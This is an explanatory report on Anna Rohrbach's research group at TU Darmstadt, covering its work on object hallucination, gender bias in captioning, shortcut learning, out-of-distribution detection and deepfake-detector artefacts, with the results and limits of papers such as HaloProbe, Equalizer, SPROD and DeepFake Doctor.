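# Anna Rohrbach's Multimodal Grounded Learning Group at TU Darmstadt and Its Work on Trustworthy AI

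## What does the group set out to do?

Anna Rohrbach is a computer scientist who combines computer vision, the automatic analysis of images and video, with natural language processing. Since September 2023 she has led the Multimodal Grounded Learning group at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Germany. She is a member of hessian.AI, a research centre that brings together 13 universities and colleges in the state of Hesse. Her group and Marcus Rohrbach's Multimodal Reliable AI group form the Multimodal AI Lab. According to TU Darmstadt, the lab aims to build AI models that are "human-centric, effective, trustworthy, and reliable".

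Rohrbach completed her doctorate at Saarland University in Saarbrücken in 2017 and then worked at the University of California, Berkeley, until she moved to Darmstadt. She came on a Start Professorship from LOEWE, the State of Hesse's research funding programme. *Research for trustworthy AI* (Hütig, 2023) puts the value of the professorship at about 4.1 million euros over six years, with two million from LOEWE and the rest from the university.

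### Grounding, hallucination and bias

A multimodal AI model handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images, video and sound. A vision-language model is a multimodal model that takes images and text and answers in text. For example, it can caption a photograph or answer a question about it. It produces its answer piece by piece, based on the image, the words so far and patterns from the training data.

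Those patterns can override the image. In *Multimodal Grounded Learning with Vision and Language*, Bogdan Ponomar gives the example of a system that writes the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" for a picture with no branch in it. Birds and branches often appear together in captions, so "branch" is a likely word after "sitting on a", whatever the picture shows. Researchers call it object hallucination when a description names an object that the image does not contain.

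The branch is also a failure of grounding, which means tying words to what is actually present in an image, a video or the world. The term also has a narrower technical use in the task of visual grounding, where a model has to locate the part of a picture that matches a short phrase such as "a black beak".

Bias here means a systematic tilt in a model's output, such as a tendency to describe people as men. Rohrbach's work before Darmstadt treats it as closely related to the problem of the missing branch, though the two look separate.

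### The 2022 lecture

Rohrbach gave the fullest statement of her research programme in a 2022 lecture, while still at Berkeley, for a charity series called "AI for Ukraine". AI House, a Ukrainian AI community, ran the series, and its head, Ponomar, published a summary of the talk. The summary is in his words and is compressed in places.

The lecture set three aims for AI models: to communicate, to ground and to learn from language. All three come from ordinary conversation. One person communicates by telling another that a blue jay is sitting on a branch. The listener grounds the words by connecting them to the bird in front of them both. If the speaker adds that blue jays like acorns, the listener learns from language something that was not visible in the scene.

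Rohrbach argues that communication needs grounding, largely using examples of captions that mention gender. A captioning model will most likely write "he" for a picture of a person on a snowboard. Such models mention gender even where a human would leave it out. The training data contain more men than women, and the models exaggerate that imbalance. In one of the lecture's examples, a woman sits at a desk with a laptop, and the model writes "man" because its prediction depends on the computer. In another, the model correctly writes "man" for a man holding a tennis racket, but it bases the word on the racket, a fault that would not show up in a score that counts only right and wrong answers.

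In both the laptop and branch examples, the image has too little influence on the model's choice of a word, so the model relies on a correlation from the training data. The result is a hallucination if the correlation concerns objects and a biased description if it concerns groups of people. This makes a good case for a shared mechanism, but not for a single cause, because imbalanced data determine which way the model errs. The claim in Ponomar's summary is only that a lack of proper grounding "may" produce bias or hallucinations.

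Rohrbach and her co-workers tried to correct the gender errors with a captioning model named Equalizer. They added two losses, which are penalties that training reduces. The appearance confusion loss penalises favouring either gender when a mask covers the person in the image, because the remaining scenery is not evidence of gender. The confidence loss penalises uncertainty about gender when the person is visible. Ponomar reports low and similar error rates for men and women. Where the gender was unclear, Equalizer produced "A person walking a dog on a leash", while two comparison models produced "A man and a dog are in the snow". The cautious wording matters as much as the error rate because it shows the model using a weaker claim that the picture supports.

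### Language advice

Language advice is guidance in ordinary words that changes how a model treats its input. In Ponomar's example, a model may mistake a bird flying over water for a duck because of the water. A person can then direct the model to focus on the bird instead. Rohrbach described the idea a year earlier in an interview for RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2021* (2021), a magazine that covered a large computer vision conference. She wanted people to correct models through language and expected this to make the models behave more fairly. She also hoped it would make them more accurate by removing biases and misleading correlations they had learned.

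The lecture's longest example of advice concerns self-driving cars. Rohrbach and her colleagues used BDD-X, a Berkeley dataset that pairs driving videos with descriptions and reasons, such as a car slowing down because it is about to turn left. One part of their system predicted the vehicle's motion and another wrote the explanation. Both used attention, a set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. The researchers trained the two parts to attend to the same regions of the image, because a fluent explanation could otherwise be unrelated to the evidence behind the driving decision.

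The system gained explanations without losing driving performance, but it neither attended to pedestrians nor reacted to them. An explanation can expose such a gap without fixing it. The researchers therefore reversed the order in their advisable model, which first summarises the scene in words and then predicts an action from that summary. This allows it to take human advice. They compared it in the driving simulator CARLA with a model that gave no explanations and one that gave explanations but took no advice. Participants trusted the advisable model most. People can trust a system that does not deserve it, so the case for the model must also rest on its driving performance.

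Two further projects in the lecture use language as "advice" in a looser sense. GALS (Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification) starts from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The researchers give CLIP a short description of the task, such as "photo of a bird", and obtain a map of the image regions that fit it. They then use the map to train a second image classifier to focus on the bird rather than the background. The advice is a single phrase that a researcher writes before training, and users make no corrections afterwards.

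K-LITE addresses a different weakness, which is that CLIP handles broad concepts well but fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, badly. K-LITE adds knowledge from outside sources to category names, for instance that sashimi is a Japanese dish of thinly sliced raw fish or meat. This improved performance on fine-grained concepts but hurt it where the source covered few of the concepts or brought in irrelevant material.

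According to the lecture, reliance on human supervision limits the whole programme, because people cannot write advice for every case. Rohrbach's long-term hope was for large grounded models that need fewer examples and less supervision, and that are compositional, meaning they can handle new combinations of known objects, attributes, numbers and relations.

### The aims after the move to Darmstadt

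Rohrbach kept these three aims when she moved to TU Darmstadt. In the February 2023 announcement, Hütig wrote that Rohrbach would develop multimodal AI that could communicate with humans, "be anchored in reality and learn from language".

In September 2023 the German Association for Pattern Recognition gave Rohrbach its annual award for young scientists. According to hessian.AI's notice of the prize, *German Pattern Recognition Award 2023 presented to Prof. Anna Rohrbach*, large language models have struggled to ground their predictions, "which hinders user trust". This is plausible, since a reader who finds one invented object in a caption has reason to doubt the rest, but the notice cites no study of users to support it.

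On its undated TU Darmstadt page, *Multimodal Grounded Learning*, the group says it aims to build models that can communicate with humans and "are grounded in reality". The problems it lists are image and video description, visual grounding, generating images from text, and multimodal fact-checking. The page does not mention learning from language, but this remains one of Rohrbach's interests. Her hessian.AI profile, *Anna Rohrbach*, lists three: explainable models, diagnosing and treating bias, and multimodal models that learn from language advice. In "Learning from Language", her 2024 keynote at LIMO, a workshop on language and multimodal models, she presented her recent efforts to build vision models that take in advice and behave better as a result.

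Fact-checking is the newest item in the group's description, though it too has roots in Berkeley. In 2021 RSIP Vision reported that Rohrbach was working on detecting multimodal misinformation online, where a false claim may rely on images as much as on text. TU Darmstadt later announced her as a panellist for its *FiF & ELIZA- Forum 2026*, a forum on disinformation and democracy on 28 October 2026.

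The two Rohrbachs teach a course together at TU Darmstadt, *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence*. Its summer 2025 outline lists bias, compositionality, explainability and scaling laws among the open issues for large multimodal models. Explainability is how well people can find out why a model gave an answer. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance changes as its size, data and computing power increase. Bias and explainability were already central to the 2022 lecture, and compositionality was part of its long-term vision.

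### Two groups in one lab

Marcus Rohrbach came to Darmstadt from Meta, also in 2023, with a Humboldt Professorship and a LOEWE professorship of his own. The web page of his group, *Multimodal Reliable AI*, lists learning from underrepresented data, increasing models' "self-awareness" and building models from modules. Self-awareness here presumably means that a model can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong. Anna Rohrbach's group thus concentrates on whether an answer is based on the image or on other evidence, and Marcus Rohrbach's on whether a user can depend on the model in unfamiliar cases.

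The boundary is loose in practice. The slides by Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025), in *DEFAME*, which present the lab's fact-checking system, carry the names of two doctoral students and both professors. TU Darmstadt lists the lab's doctoral students together, without assigning them to one group or the other. In May 2026 there were twelve of them, with these research areas:

| Research area | Doctoral students | What it involves |
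|---|---|---|
| Multimodal fact-checking | Tobias Braun, Mark Rothermel | Gathering evidence on claims that may include images or video, and judging them |
| Multimodal deepfake detection | Marcel Klemt, Carlotta Segna | Recognising synthetic or manipulated media |
| Multimodal hallucination | Reihaneh Zohrabi | Finding and reducing content that the input does not support |
| Compositionality | Yujin Jeong | Handling new combinations of known elements |
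| Selective prediction | Tobias Wieczorek | Letting a model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong |
| Modularity and adaptability | Hector Garcia Rodriguez, Nishad Singhi | Building models from separable parts and adjusting them to new tasks |
| Machine unlearning, diffusion models | Jonas Grebe | Removing unwanted content or abilities from trained models, including image generators |
| Reasoning and generation | Akshita Gupta | Drawing conclusions from several kinds of data and producing new content |
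| Efficient models and video understanding | Mohamed Abdelsalam | Reducing the computation that multimodal models need |

Members of the lab have published on several of these areas: object hallucination (HaloProbe), shortcuts and composition, and fact-checking (DEFAME and the VeriTaS benchmark). They have also studied backdoors in image generators, which are hidden triggers that make a model produce output an attacker has chosen. No student's entry mentions language advice, bias or explainability, although Anna Rohrbach's profile lists all three as interests. Short labels are weak evidence of what people work on, but these suggest that the lab's focus has shifted toward detecting and measuring errors.

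### What "trustworthy" covers

The lab's mission statement does not define "trustworthy". In the lecture, the profiles and the group pages, the word mostly refers to properties of a model's output. A trustworthy model in this sense describes what is there, treats groups of people fairly and gives the actual reasons for its decisions. Marcus Rohrbach's side of the lab adds reliability. In *Prof. Dr. Marcus Rohrbach*, he describes his interest as "how to make models reliable so we can trust them".

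Hütig's announcement goes further and gives both professors the goal of intelligent systems "in harmony with the European value system". It does not specify those values or how to test a model against them.

Marcus Rohrbach, one of three spokespersons for the large research cluster Reasonable Artificial Intelligence, said in TU Darmstadt's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) that current AI systems "are inadequate and pose some risks". He pointed to their heavy use of resources, weak reasoning and poor adaptation to change. When the cluster won its funding, he called for Europe to combine innovation with "ethical standards, efficiency and transparency", according to hessian.AI's announcement, *Reasonable and safe*. Anna Rohrbach is one of the cluster's 18 participating researchers, according to *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence*, its entry in the German Research Foundation (DFG)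 project database. Neither her statements in these sources nor the lab's descriptions of its aims take a position on AI regulation or catastrophic risk from AI.

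## Can a model's object hallucinations be detected and removed?

### Counting hallucinated objects

Reducing object hallucination requires a way to count it. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which researchers still use widely. It consists of two scores, and lower is better for both:

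CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

For example, one model produced the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph with no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/3, or 0.33. CHAIRs is 1, since the only caption contains a hallucination. A second model's caption left out the bench and scored 0 on both measures. Yet the score on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, was higher for the caption with the bench, at 0.87 compared with 0.54.

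The researchers used COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with object labels and human-written captions. They matched the words of each generated caption to 80 object categories, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears in either the labels or the human captions. Both sources are necessary because people leave things out of captions, while the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables. CHAIR can only detect invented objects that belong to the 80 categories, so it would miss the invented branch in the bird caption.

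Captioning models of the time hallucinated objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions, depending on the model. Training a model to maximise CIDEr often raised this share, in one case from 8.4% to 13.6%. The models that hallucinated most tended to make errors that a language model without access to the image would also make. Hallucinated objects appeared late in the caption, on average as the sixth word of nine.

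### Why average attention misleads

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) is a detector for object hallucinations in current vision-language models. For each object word in a caption, it estimates the probability that the object is in the image. The team, which includes both Rohrbachs and researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Iran, published the work at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

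Several earlier detectors use low attention to the image as a sign of hallucination, on the assumption that a model relies less on the image when a word comes from language patterns. Zohrabi and colleagues tested this on 5,000 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. Correct object words received more image attention than hallucinated ones on average, but at most positions in the caption, the hallucinated words received as much or more.

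Invented numbers show how both can be true:

| | Image attention, early words | Image attention, late words | Share of words that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Hallucinated words have higher attention than other words both early and late in the caption. But attention falls over the caption, and hallucinated words mostly come late, so their average is lower (0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16). This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A detector based on the average would mostly detect how late a word comes.

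Repetition also distorts the comparison. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions that object again. Captions often repeat real objects but usually mention hallucinated ones only once, so first mentions make up a larger share of hallucinated mentions than of real ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared.

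Some image regions attract a lot of attention without supplying useful evidence, and in LLaVA's last layers hallucinated words sometimes received more attention than correct ones. A lack of attention to the image therefore doesn't fully explain hallucination.

### Combining two kinds of evidence

Position and repetition help predict hallucination, but they are so easy to learn that a detector may rely on them and neglect the subtler signals inside the model. Correct words also outnumber hallucinated ones by more than five to one, which rewards a detector for labeling every word as correct. HaloProbe addresses this by training two separate networks, whose outputs are *f* and *g*.

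The network for *f* receives the internal signals, which include measures of the model's confidence in the word and attention statistics for each of LLaVA's 1,024 attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention weights. The network also receives position and repetition, but the researchers rebalance its training data so that half the words are correct at any given position and repetition count, and those two features no longer predict the answer on their own. The output *f* is the probability that the object is real under this artificial even split.

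The network for *g* trains on the natural data and receives only an object word's position in the caption and how often the caption has mentioned the object. It outputs the probability that the word is real.

Bayes' rule combines the two. Since real and hallucinated words are equally common in the balanced data, the odds from the first network equal a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the internal signals are in each case:

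*f* / (1 − *f*) = P(signals | real) / P(signals | hallucinated)

Both probabilities on the right are for a given position and repetition count. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds, *g* / (1 − *g*), gives the odds that the object is real. Converted back into a probability, this is:

P(real) = *fg* / (*fg* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*))

Suppose that *f* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.9. The probability that the object is real is then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The internal signals suggest a hallucination, but the model so rarely hallucinates objects in that position that this one is probably real. With the same signals at a later position, where *g* is 0.6, the probability drops to about 0.39.

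### Two ways to remove the objects

Many earlier methods reduce hallucination by changing a model's attention weights as it generates text. Zohrabi and colleagues found that this can degrade the text. One such intervention lengthened the longest repeated passage in LLaVA-1.5's captions from about three tokens (words or pieces of words) to seven on average. In one extreme case, a description of a rice dish kept repeating "rice and rice pilaf". HaloProbe instead acts on the model's output, without changing its internal workings.

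One remedy is to choose among candidate captions. The model writes five continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and HaloProbe scores them. Likely hallucinations lower a candidate's score, and likely correct objects raise it slightly, so that a caption isn't chosen just because it names no objects. The model then continues from the best candidate and repeats the process. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

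The other remedy is to edit the finished caption. The researchers put a dollar sign before each object that HaloProbe flags and instruct GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to remove only the marked objects. In a description of three laptops on a kitchen counter, GPT-5 removed two keyboards, a mouse, a bowl, a cup and a bottle that were not in the image. In a description of a street scene, however, it also removed a statement that had not been marked, which said a police officer was "ensuring public safety".

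### How well it works

On LLaVA-1.5, HaloProbe classified 90.0% of object words correctly, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. This gap is hard to interpret because a detector that labeled every object real would score over 84%. AUROC is a better measure here. It is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real object above a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so chance is 50%. HaloProbe reached 93.5%, and the best earlier method reached 90.2%.

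The paper also reports 92.5% precision and 95.8% recall, but these measure how well HaloProbe recognises *correct* objects. Together with the accuracy, they imply that it catches only about 60% of hallucinated mentions and that about a quarter of the words it flags are correct.

Even so, removing the flagged objects had a large effect. The following results are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, followed by editing with GPT-5:

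| Model | Captions with a hallucination (CHAIRs) | Hallucinated object mentions (CHAIRi) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% → 17.6% | 15.2% → 5.2% | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Shikra | 53.0% → 15.6% | 15.9% → 5.0% | 72.4 → 73.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6% → 11.8% | 9.8% → 4.1% | 69.4 → 70.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% → 16.6% | 8.7% → 5.1% | 74.5 → 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% → 12.2% | 8.0% → 4.3% | 74.6 → 74.6 |

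The starting rates are higher than in 2018 partly because the models now write detailed descriptions, and longer text has more room for error. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions average about 90 tokens.

F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are real with the share of real objects that the caption mentions. It barely changed even though the edited captions contained far fewer false mentions, which suggests that they also leave out some real objects. This tradeoff is good for users who prefer a short caption to a wrong one.

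The best earlier method brought LLaVA-1.5 down to 25.0% under greedy decoding, with a slightly higher F1 of 76.1. Choosing among candidates with HaloProbe gave 25.2%. On this model, HaloProbe therefore has a clear advantage only when it is used to edit captions, which requires a second, powerful language model.

Zohrabi and colleagues then tested HaloProbe with individual parts removed. Averaged over three ways of generating and correcting captions, the full system left 19.4% of captions with a hallucination. This rose to 36.1% without information about where words come and how often they recur, 25.8% without the split into two networks, and 22.0% without the detailed attention signals. Attention mattered more for detection alone, where removing it lowered AUROC from 93.5% to 82.8%, while removing position and repetition lowered it only to 92.1%. Attention is thus informative when the detector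 can use each head separately, but removing hallucinations depends heavily on word position and repetition.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

HaloProbe is trained on labels from CHAIR and also evaluated with CHAIR, so it could learn CHAIR's systematic mistakes and be scored as correct for repeating them. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several such mistakes. CHAIR can mistake the colour orange for the fruit. It counts "people" as a hallucination if a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy a sunny day. It also misses an invented second person when the picture shows only one. Human judgements of the corrected captions would be a useful independent check.

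The comparison with other methods is also imprecise. Most of the figures for the other methods come from the original papers, which used different samples of COCO images. Zohrabi and colleagues reran only one competing removal method, PAI, under their own conditions. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 17.6% and 25.0%, but smaller differences deserve little weight.

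All the models in the main tests are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). HaloProbe needs the attention weights of every head, which outside researchers cannot obtain for commercial models available only through an online service. The detector's number of inputs depends on the model's architecture, so it does not simply transfer from one model to another.

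### Do internal signals stay reliable?

Chen and colleagues at Princeton University independently tested seven detectors that use signals from the model itself. They did not test HaloProbe, but their results bear on its design. The best of the seven reached an AUROC of 84.0% on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. A score based only on a word's position divided by the caption's length, which uses neither the image nor the caption's meaning, reached 84.7%.

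To test whether the detectors were using an object's position in the caption, the researchers deleted the sentences before the object and measured how its score changed. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative filler, which removed their meaning but kept the object's position about the same. For two attention-based detectors on the larger LLaVA-1.5, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the change in score. These detectors also kept most of their performance when a blank grey image replaced the photograph, so they were hardly checking the caption against the picture.

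Position works as a cue because models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small, uncertain ones later. Chen and colleagues reversed this order by asking for the least obvious objects first, as a visually impaired user might. The two attention-based detectors then performed close to chance on the larger LLaVA-1.5. The dependence on position was weaker in newer models, including Qwen3-VL.

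This supports Zohrabi and colleagues' criticism of average attention. HaloProbe's AUROC of 93.5% is also well above what position alone achieves. The figures are not directly comparable, however, because Chen and colleagues counted only the first mention of each object, while HaloProbe's test includes repeated mentions, which are mostly correct and therefore easier to classify.

HaloProbe still has this problem, because *g* describes the usual order of a caption. If a new instruction changes that order, *g* will be wrong until someone retrains it. Zohrabi and colleagues tested an artificial version of this case, with hallucinated words from early positions and correct words from late ones. HaloProbe's accuracy fell to 62.3%. Separating the two kinds of evidence still helped, since an ordinary classifier was close to chance at 52.7%.

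### Errors beyond objects

A caption can name only objects that are in the image and still get their colour, number or position wrong. Zohrabi and colleagues adapted HaloProbe to questions about such details in the existing AMBER benchmark. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 88.1% on attributes such as colour, and from 67.4% to 81.2% on relations between objects. In this test the detector only has to keep or reverse a yes-or-no answer, which is much easier than finding the wrong detail in a paragraph.

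Other work from 2026 suggests that the harder task is far from solved. According to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026), the FINER study by Rui Xiao, Sanghwan Kim, Zeynep Akata and collaborators found that models often confirm details that are not there when a question becomes very specific.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams had to mark the exact passages that were wrong in model answers and classify each error as invention, mischaracterisation, misreading of text, miscounting or other. The answers were in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Many of the images and questions came from datasets designed to provoke mistakes.

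The best systems reached an average correlation of 0.58 with the human annotations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This fell to 0.46 when they also had to name the type of error. The overlap between the passages they marked and those the annotators marked was 0.51. The rankings were also unstable, and the leading English system could place anywhere from first to tenth when the organisers resampled the test questions. HaloProbe did not take part, and its 90% accuracy on 80 kinds of object cannot be compared with these scores. The scores do show how much of the problem lies outside what CHAIR measures.

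### Declining to answer

Selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, is another way to limit hallucinations. As Wieczorek explains in *Tobias Wieczorek M.Sc*, his TU Darmstadt profile, declining is far better than giving a wrong answer in uses such as medical imaging or assistance for visually impaired people. Most benchmarks, however, penalise a refusal and an error equally. Wieczorek belongs to Marcus Rohrbach's Multimodal Reliable AI group, which also led a study of selective prediction in compressed models. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2026) examines quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. The team measured the share of questions a model can answer while getting no more than 1% of its answers wrong. For Idefics3-8B,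 the best 4-bit version needed about 75% less memory and cut accuracy only from 79.3% to 78.1%, but the share of questions it could answer at that error rate fell from 23.6% to 18.0%. Adding a Selector, a small network trained to predict whether an answer is correct, raised the share to 32.9%, above that of the uncompressed model without one. At 3 bits the Selector could no longer make up for the loss, and with unfamiliar questions and poor photographs it delayed the decline in reliability but did not prevent it.

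## Do models rely on the right evidence?

A model can be right for the wrong reason when it relies on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not a reason for it. The tennis racket in Rohrbach's 2022 lecture is a shortcut to the word "man", and a word's position and repetition are shortcuts whose influence HaloProbe has to limit. Shortcuts are hard to notice because they raise a model's score as long as the test data follow the same pattern as the training data.

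### Guessing gender from objects

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced Equalizer, the captioning model from the lecture. The team, which included Rohrbach, started from an existing model, Show and Tell, and trained it on COCO photographs. They used the human-written captions to classify photographs as showing a man or a woman, and there were about three times as many images of men as of women.

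The appearance confusion loss applies to a copy of the photograph in which a uniform patch covers the person. Wherever the human caption has a gendered word, the penalty is:

| P("woman") − P("man") |

It is zero when the model finds both words equally likely. The confidence loss applies to the original photograph. For a picture of a woman, it is:

P("man") / P("woman")

Suppose the model gives "man" a probability of 0.2, "woman" 0.5 and "person" 0.3. The penalty is the ratio of "man" to "woman", 0.4, which is low even though "person" remains a likely choice. The model can therefore learn to tell men from women without having to mention gender every time.

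The table shows how often the captions named the right gender, the wrong one or none:

| Training | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: none | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 47.7% | 33.8% | 18.5% | 75.9% | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

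Equalizer cut the share of women described as men by more than half. It also became more cautious about men, using the correct gendered word for them less often. Simply balancing the number of men and women in the training data achieved almost nothing. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because the associations with particular objects remain. For example, women may still appear with umbrellas more often than men do.

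The researchers also tested whether the gendered words depended on the person in the image. They used Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each image region contributed to a word, and checked whether the strongest point lay on the person. For images of men, it lay on the person in 45.2% of cases with Equalizer and 34.3% with standard training, compared with 19.5% for a random point. Equalizer therefore weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. Even when a patch covered the person, Equalizer produced male words about twice as often as female ones.

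The method needs an outline of each person and a human decision about what counts as evidence of gender. Burns and colleagues note that Equalizer can still infer gender from clothing such as a dress, which may be inappropriate in some uses. The labels also record the gender that annotators perceived, which may differ from how the person identifies.

### Unfamiliar animals on familiar backgrounds

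Shortcuts also affect how well a model recognises unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on dogs, foxes and wolves has no correct label for a cat, so it should flag the picture instead of naming one of the three. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution because it comes from a different source or class than the training data.

If most of the dogs in a classifier's training images stand on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a dog. If those images include no cats, a cat on a laptop is then easy to detect as unfamiliar, but the classifier may mistake a cat on grass for a dog. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani et al., 2025) addresses this harder case with a method called SPROD. Both Rohrbachs are co-authors.

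Many detectors use the classifier's confidence to judge whether a picture is familiar. But the probabilities of the known classes must add up to 100%, so a picture unlike any of them can still receive a high probability for one. SPROD uses an existing image model to turn each training picture into a list of numbers, then averages the lists in each class to get a prototype. It flags a new picture if its numbers are far from every prototype.

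A single average would still be biased, because the many dogs on grass would pull the dog prototype toward grass. SPROD corrects this in two further steps:

1. It classifies the training pictures by their nearest prototype and gives the misclassified ones prototypes of their own. Dogs that it took for wolves, perhaps because they stand in snow, form one such group.
2. It reassigns every dog picture to the nearest of the dog prototypes and recalculates the averages.

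The dog class now has separate prototypes for its typical and atypical members, so a cat on grass is less likely to lie close to any of them. SPROD needs no background labels, examples of unfamiliar inputs or retraining of the image model.

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other methods on five datasets, using ResNet-50, a standard image model. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, where chance is again 50%:

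| Dataset | Known classes | Misleading cue | SPROD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 bird types | Background | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| CelebA | 2 hair colours | Gender | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| UrbanCars | 2 car types | Background and nearby object | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 24 animals | Background | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 100 classes | Various | 85.3% | 85.2% |

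SPROD averaged 85.0%, against 80.3% for the next best method, KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training pictures. On three of the five datasets, some other method came within 0.2 points of SPROD. SPROD's main advantage is that it does well on all five, while its competitors each fail on some. This helps in practice because users rarely know in advance which shortcut their data contain.

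SPROD still mistakes many unfamiliar pictures for familiar ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, it accepted 49.1% of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 58.4% for KNN. On CelebA, SPROD accepted 93.7%. Zohrabi and colleagues list its need for class labels as a limitation and do not explain theoretically why distance works better than confidence. They also found that fine-tuning the image model on each dataset generally made detection worse.

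### Silence as a sign of a fake

Some shortcuts come from the way researchers built a dataset. One example is in deepfake detection, which can help fact-checkers judge whether a video is authentic. In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) examined two datasets of real and fake talking-head videos, FakeAVCeleb (about 21,000 videos) and DeepSpeak v1 (about 13,000).

Earlier work had found that some fake videos in FakeAVCeleb begin with a brief silence that the real ones lack. Klemt and colleagues showed that this silence occurs in every type of fake with synthetic sound in the dataset. A detector can therefore score well by checking the first few milliseconds, without learning anything about voices or lips.

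To measure the effect, the researchers built SIMBA, a simple detector that processes sound and video separately and then combines them. They left one type of manipulation out of training, tested SIMBA on it, and repeated the test after cutting the silence from the videos. They address the problem with temporal jittering, which starts each training clip at a random point in the video. Most clips then lack the opening silence, so it is no longer a reliable cue.

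These are the AUROC figures on FakeAVCeleb for the SIMBA version that also learns to tell types of fake apart:

| Start of training clips | All types, full videos | All types, silence cut | Only the sound is fake, full videos | Only the sound is fake, silence cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 95.2% | 79.5% | 100.0% | 53.7% |
| Random | 93.9% | 93.7% | 93.9% | 92.6% |

Without jittering, SIMBA detected fake sound in real videos almost perfectly, but cutting the silence reduced its performance nearly to chance. With jittering, it scored slightly lower on full videos, and the cut made little difference. The lower score is therefore a better measure of how well SIMBA detects fake sound.

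DeepSpeak v1 has a weaker version of the problem, mainly in videos with manipulated lips. A simpler SIMBA that only separates real from fake lost 5.3 points on average when the researchers cut the silence. After training with jittering, it gained 2.4 points instead. Jittering works here because the cue is at the start of the recording, so it would probably not help against a flaw that runs through the whole soundtrack.

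Klemt and colleagues also found leaks in the usual test on FakeAVCeleb. The test treated videos made with the same lip-synchronisation program as different manipulations if one had real sound and the other fake sound, so a detector could train on visual traces it should not have seen before the test. The researchers regrouped the videos to prevent this.

When Klemt and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on the other, two older video-only detectors beat SIMBA on average, even though the researchers gave those two a chance-level score wherever only the sound was fake. Each dataset contains only one method of faking sound, so the results give little indication of how detectors would handle other synthetic voices. The researchers could not compare many earlier detectors because the code for those detectors is not public.

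### What happened to demographic bias?

Neither SPROD nor *DeepFake Doctor* measures demographic bias. SPROD's CelebA test uses gender as the misleading cue, but it measures whether a detector recognises that bald men belong to neither hair-colour class, not whether it treats men and women differently. In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt and colleagues caution that their models may have learned biases from the data, but they report no error rates by gender or ethnicity.

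The group's recent papers on hallucination and composition do not measure demographic bias either. The focus in this work has shifted from bias to shortcuts in general, but a method that removes a background cue does not make a model fair to groups of people.

Other researchers have continued the earlier work and shown that the problem persists. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) reports that 22 open vision-language models reproduced occupational imbalances between men and women. The models also tended to attribute more skills and positive traits to women and more negative traits to men.

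*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in a very large set of web images by perceived gender and ethnicity. How often each gender appeared with a concept in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. This fits the failure of simple balancing in 2018, since it matters which things occur together.

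### Choosing a caption by removing noise

A woman on a snowboard is a rare combination of common elements. A model with good compositionality could describe her correctly even if its training images showed only men on snowboards.

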